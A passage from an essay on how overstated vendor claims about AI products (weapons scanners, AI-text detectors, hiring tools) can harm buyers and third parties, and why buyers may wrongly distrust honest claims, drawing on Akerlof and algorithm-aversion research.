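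It is harder to show that Evolv's advertising for its scanners caused harm. A school stabbing followed after the scanners missed a knife, but blaming the advertising means assuming that the school would otherwise have bought something that caught the knife. That is plausible, since an ordinary metal detector can find a seven-inch knife, but the school might also have bought nothing.

An overstated claim can mislead a buyer without harming them. For example, a lawyer may believe that a research tool is "hallucination-free" but still check every case out of habit. Harm can also occur when the buyer isn't misled, as when a university knows a detector's error rates precisely but still punishes a student because of a single flag.

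Overstated claims may do the most harm to people who never saw them, such as job applicants. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. This could happen, for example, if a tool favours a group for one kind of job and disfavours it for another, so that the average looks fine. The employer might be satisfied with such a tool, and a survey of the vendor's customers would then not reveal the harm to applicants.

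The harm that Akerlof described, the loss of careful sellers, remains a prediction. Confirming it would require evidence that AI companies cut their testing, or closed, because customers wouldn't pay for testing. The fact sheets are consistent with this, since vendors gained little by reporting results, but they are equally consistent with vendors having tested their products and seen no reason to publish the results.

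### When buyers distrust good claims

When a seller claims "98 percent accurate" but won't describe the test, a buyer has too little information to rely on the figure and is sensible to discount it. Discounting the claim becomes a mistake when the seller has supplied good evidence and the buyer ignores it.

People seem prone to reject software once they have seen it fail. In five studies published as *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between a forecasting algorithm and a human forecaster. Those who had watched the algorithm perform, errors included, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. A seller who honestly publishes an error rate may therefore lose customers to a rival, or to a person, whose error rate is higher but unpublished.

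Dismissing all AI products of one kind can do buyers considerable harm. A school that reads about Workado and concludes that all detectors are no better than chance will ignore Pangram, which did far better in the Notre Dame tests. The school might be right to avoid detectors, but for other reasons. An employer that drops AI screening because "all AI is biased" goes back to human recruiters, although large American employers did worse than most of the newer models in the résumé tests.

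Evidence the buyer can check protects a careful seller better than a more emphatic claim does, because a careless seller can make the same claim for free. In the hiring example, employers would pay $100,000 for a tool they knew was well tested, which is $20,000 more than it costs to supply. A careful seller could spend up to $20,000 per customer on convincing proof without losing money. It might pay for a trial on the employer's own past applicants, with the employer choosing the cases and keeping the answers hidden until the tool has finished.
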